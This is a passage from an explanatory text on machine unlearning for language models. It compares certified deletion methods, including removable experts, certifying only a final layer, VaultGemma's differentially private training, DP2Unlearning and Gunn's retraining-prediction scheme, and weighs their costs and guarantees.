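Sharing weights between experts causes a similar problem. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) builds a model from existing specialist models, averaging the weights outside the experts. Suppose one such weight is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in three specialist models, so the average is 0.5. If the third model's owner withdraws, the correct average is 0.3. Keeping 0.5 would let anyone who has the first two models work out the 0.9. The paper recommends updating the average as experts leave if perfect unlearning is necessary, and keeping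 the full average otherwise.

Dividing a model into experts does not guarantee that knowledge stays in one of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trains a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in certain experts, which the developer removes before public release, though authorized users can have the full version. The method then applies a light round of RMU, the heuristic that disrupts a model's activations. Together, these steps remove about as much of the targeted knowledge as the strongest heuristic methods. The result may be useful, but it has no certificate, because the remaining experts and the shared weights may also have learned from the hazardous text.

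### Certifying only the last stage

A provider can also freeze a language model and certify deletion only from a small layer trained on top. Zhao and colleagues did this with a 3,073-weight safety classifier on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Checks against the retrained weights took a median of 2.6 seconds when the software built the proof from scratch, and 1.1 seconds when it reused information from earlier deletions. The first method stored about 300 megabytes and the second about 450. Building the proof from scratch still took less computation overall unless the provider ran more than about 22 checks per 1,000 deletion requests, because the second method has work to do after every request.

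Neither version could cover the whole language model. Most of the storage is used for tables with one entry for every pair of weights. Such a table takes up about 76 megabytes for 3,073 weights, but would take up about 72 exabytes, or 72 million terabytes, for 3 billion weights.

As with the image classifiers built on public networks, the guarantee covers only the data used to train the top layer. If the volunteer's history was also in the frozen model's training data, someone could still extract it from that model.

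This may be acceptable if the provider knows that the sensitive records entered only in the last stage, as when a hospital trains a classifier on private notes using a model released before those notes existed. A provider who doesn't know what is in the earlier training data can't rule out that it also contains sensitive records. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *VaultGemma* to adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because a label such as "private" can give a false sense of security when the model has already memorized personal information.

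### Private training from the start

Google tried to avoid this problem by training a whole language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. It has 1 billion weights and was, at its release, the largest openly available model trained this way from the start. The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If someone asks the provider to delete one such sequence, the provider can leave the model unchanged and still meet those limits.

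Private training needs very large batches to keep the noise small compared with the sum of the gradients. In VaultGemma, the noise in each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the maximum length allowed for one sequence's gradient. Across a billion weights, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as that limit. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, so the sum of their gradients could be up to 518,000 times as long as the limit. With the same noise and a batch of 5,000, the noise would be about four times as long as the largest possible sum.

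Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, nearly half as many as the model with 8 billion weights in the earlier calculation.

The loss of quality was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which is several years older. The scores are percentages.

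| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest on TriviaQA, as we would expect, because a model that is barely affected by any single sequence has trouble learning facts that appear in only a few. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2.

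Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they accepted continuations with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had reproduced some of its training text.

### How far one sequence goes

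The certificate weakens quickly as people delete more text. The next table shows by how much, using the rule for deleting several records from a differentially private model and the exact sum for delta.

| Sequences deleted | Epsilon | Delta | Highest catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10^−10 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10^−9 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | over 99.9% |

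For ten sequences, the factor e^ε is about 485 million. The certificate would therefore still allow a detector with a false alarm rate of one in a billion to identify about half of the models trained on the deleted text.

Ten sequences is not much text, since a 3,000-token document takes up at least three. Some documents also appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under VaultGemma's guarantee. Deleting a 3,000-token document that appears seven times could mean deleting 21 sequences.

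These figures are upper limits on what someone could detect, and the true leakage may be much smaller. A calculation designed for groups of sequences might also give a smaller epsilon than simple multiplication. But a provider that needs a meaningful certificate for whole documents, or for everything one person wrote, would have to design its training to protect that larger unit, which would probably mean more noise, larger batches or a worse model.

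### A private model as a starting point

A developer can recover some of the lost quality by fine-tuning a private model on ordinary data. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) propose doing this in three stages. The developer first trains a base model with differential privacy and keeps it indefinitely, then fine-tunes a copy on all the original data for the first release. When someone asks for deletion, the developer discards that copy and fine-tunes the private base on the retain set alone.

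The second fine-tuning is post-processing of the private base model, so the base model's epsilon and delta still apply. Al Mahmud and colleagues report that the resulting models perform about as well as retrained ones, at about half the cost.

Preparing a model for deletion also takes compute. Suppose the private base and the first fine-tuning together need more compute than an ordinary model, and the extra equals 1.5 full training runs. If each round of deletion then saves half a training run, the provider breaks even after three rounds. Epsilon still grows in proportion to the number of records deleted, so with VaultGemma as the base, deleting ten sequences would again give an epsilon of 20.

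Al Mahmud and colleagues also propose a way to make the base model private with less computation, by randomly replacing noun phrases in the training text with words of similar meaning. Text that nobody will ask to delete, such as Wikipedia, can stay as it is. The replacements can hide a name or a diagnosis in a private document, but the document's other words are left unchanged, so the replacements do not by themselves give a certificate for the whole document.

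Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that the law does not require removing every trace of a document. Under European law, anonymized data are no longer personal data, and copyright law mainly restricts copying the wording. If courts agree, a provider could reasonably accept a moderate epsilon. However, they also cite the view that epsilon should not exceed 1 for meaningful protection, and that values above 10 are too weak. VaultGemma's epsilon is above 1 even for one sequence.

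### Comparing the options

The cheapest option depends on where the deleted data entered the model and how much of it there is.

| Option | What the guarantee covers | Compute for a deletion | Extra storage | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | all training data, exactly | one full training | none beyond the retain set | unchanged |
| Replay | all training data, exactly | about half a training for one random example, nearly all of it for many | a log and many saved copies | unchanged |
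| Removable adapters | fine-tuning data, exactly | none at first | little, unless the provider trains several versions | loses later slices |
| Removable experts | a whole contributed dataset, exactly | none for the whole dataset, one expert's training for a single record | one set of experts per dataset | loses that dataset's contribution |
| Small layer on a frozen model | the layer's own data, within a proven distance, or certified if the provider adds noise | seconds | hundreds of megabytes for 3,073 weights | limited by the frozen model |
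| Private pretraining | each sequence, weakening with every deletion | none | none | much worse |
| Private base, then fine-tuning | the same as the private base | about half a training | the private base | close to retraining |

If a patient's record is in a hospital's fine-tuning data, retraining that hospital's adapter or expert removes it exactly, with a small fraction of the computation needed for full retraining. For a web page in the original training text, the options are retraining, replay and some form of private training. Only replay can save computation without affecting quality, and it saves little when deletion requests are numerous and scattered.

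None of these options helps someone who has only the finished weights of an ordinary language model and the text to be removed. Most developers in that situation use gradient ascent or NPO.

### Predicting what a retrained model would do

Sometimes a provider only needs to know how a retrained model would behave. Gunn's prediction scheme can estimate this from one large calculation that the provider runs during training. The provider does not need to know then which examples people will ask to delete, or which measurement, such as the probability of a certain answer, will matter.

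The idea is to make each example's influence adjustable with a variable w, which is 0 if training uses the example fully and 1 if it leaves the example out. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each example's value in turn, and the values are 4 and then 6. If we keep w as a symbol for the first example, the weight becomes 2 − 2w after the first step and 4 − w after the second. This one calculation gives both the result of training on both examples (4, when w is 0) and the result of training without the first (3, when w is 1).

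A real model has millions of examples and a much more complicated formula. Gunn replaces the formula with a short polynomial approximation and gives each example a random multiple of a single symbol, z. One run mixes the effects of all the examples, but the scheme can estimate the effect of removing any small set of them by combining many runs with different random multiples.

For an error of about ε (not the epsilon of a certificate), the resources needed for training, storage and prediction grow by a factor of roughly 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much. Even modest accuracy takes a lot of compute and storage. Gunn's main test used 500 random runs, each of which takes at least as much compute as an ordinary training run. With a polynomial of degree 3, storing the results for a model with 8 billion weights would take at least 24 terabytes. The scheme uses fewer resources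 than retraining only if a provider has many hundreds of questions, since the same stored results can answer them all.

The accuracy also depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order terms of the polynomial to shrink very quickly. Gunn found that they shrank fast enough in microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. In one test, the scheme predicted the model's loss on the name "max" after all 18 names containing an "x" were removed, and polynomials of degree 2 and 3 did better than a straight line. Gunn had slightly changed the model and its optimizer, partly to make training smoother, and did not measure how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset.

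With the scheme, a developer could predict whether a retrained Delphi-2M would give the volunteer's heart disease a probability of 30% or 0.1%. Gradient ascent and NPO lack this target. The scheme does not produce a model the developer could release, because stability guarantees accurate predictions for particular measurements, but an estimate of the weights could be far off. Gunn cautions that such predictions alone do not solve unlearning and can even harm privacy if applied carelessly. The stored results still depend on the deleted history, so a provider who keeps them has not deleted everything it learned from the volunteer.
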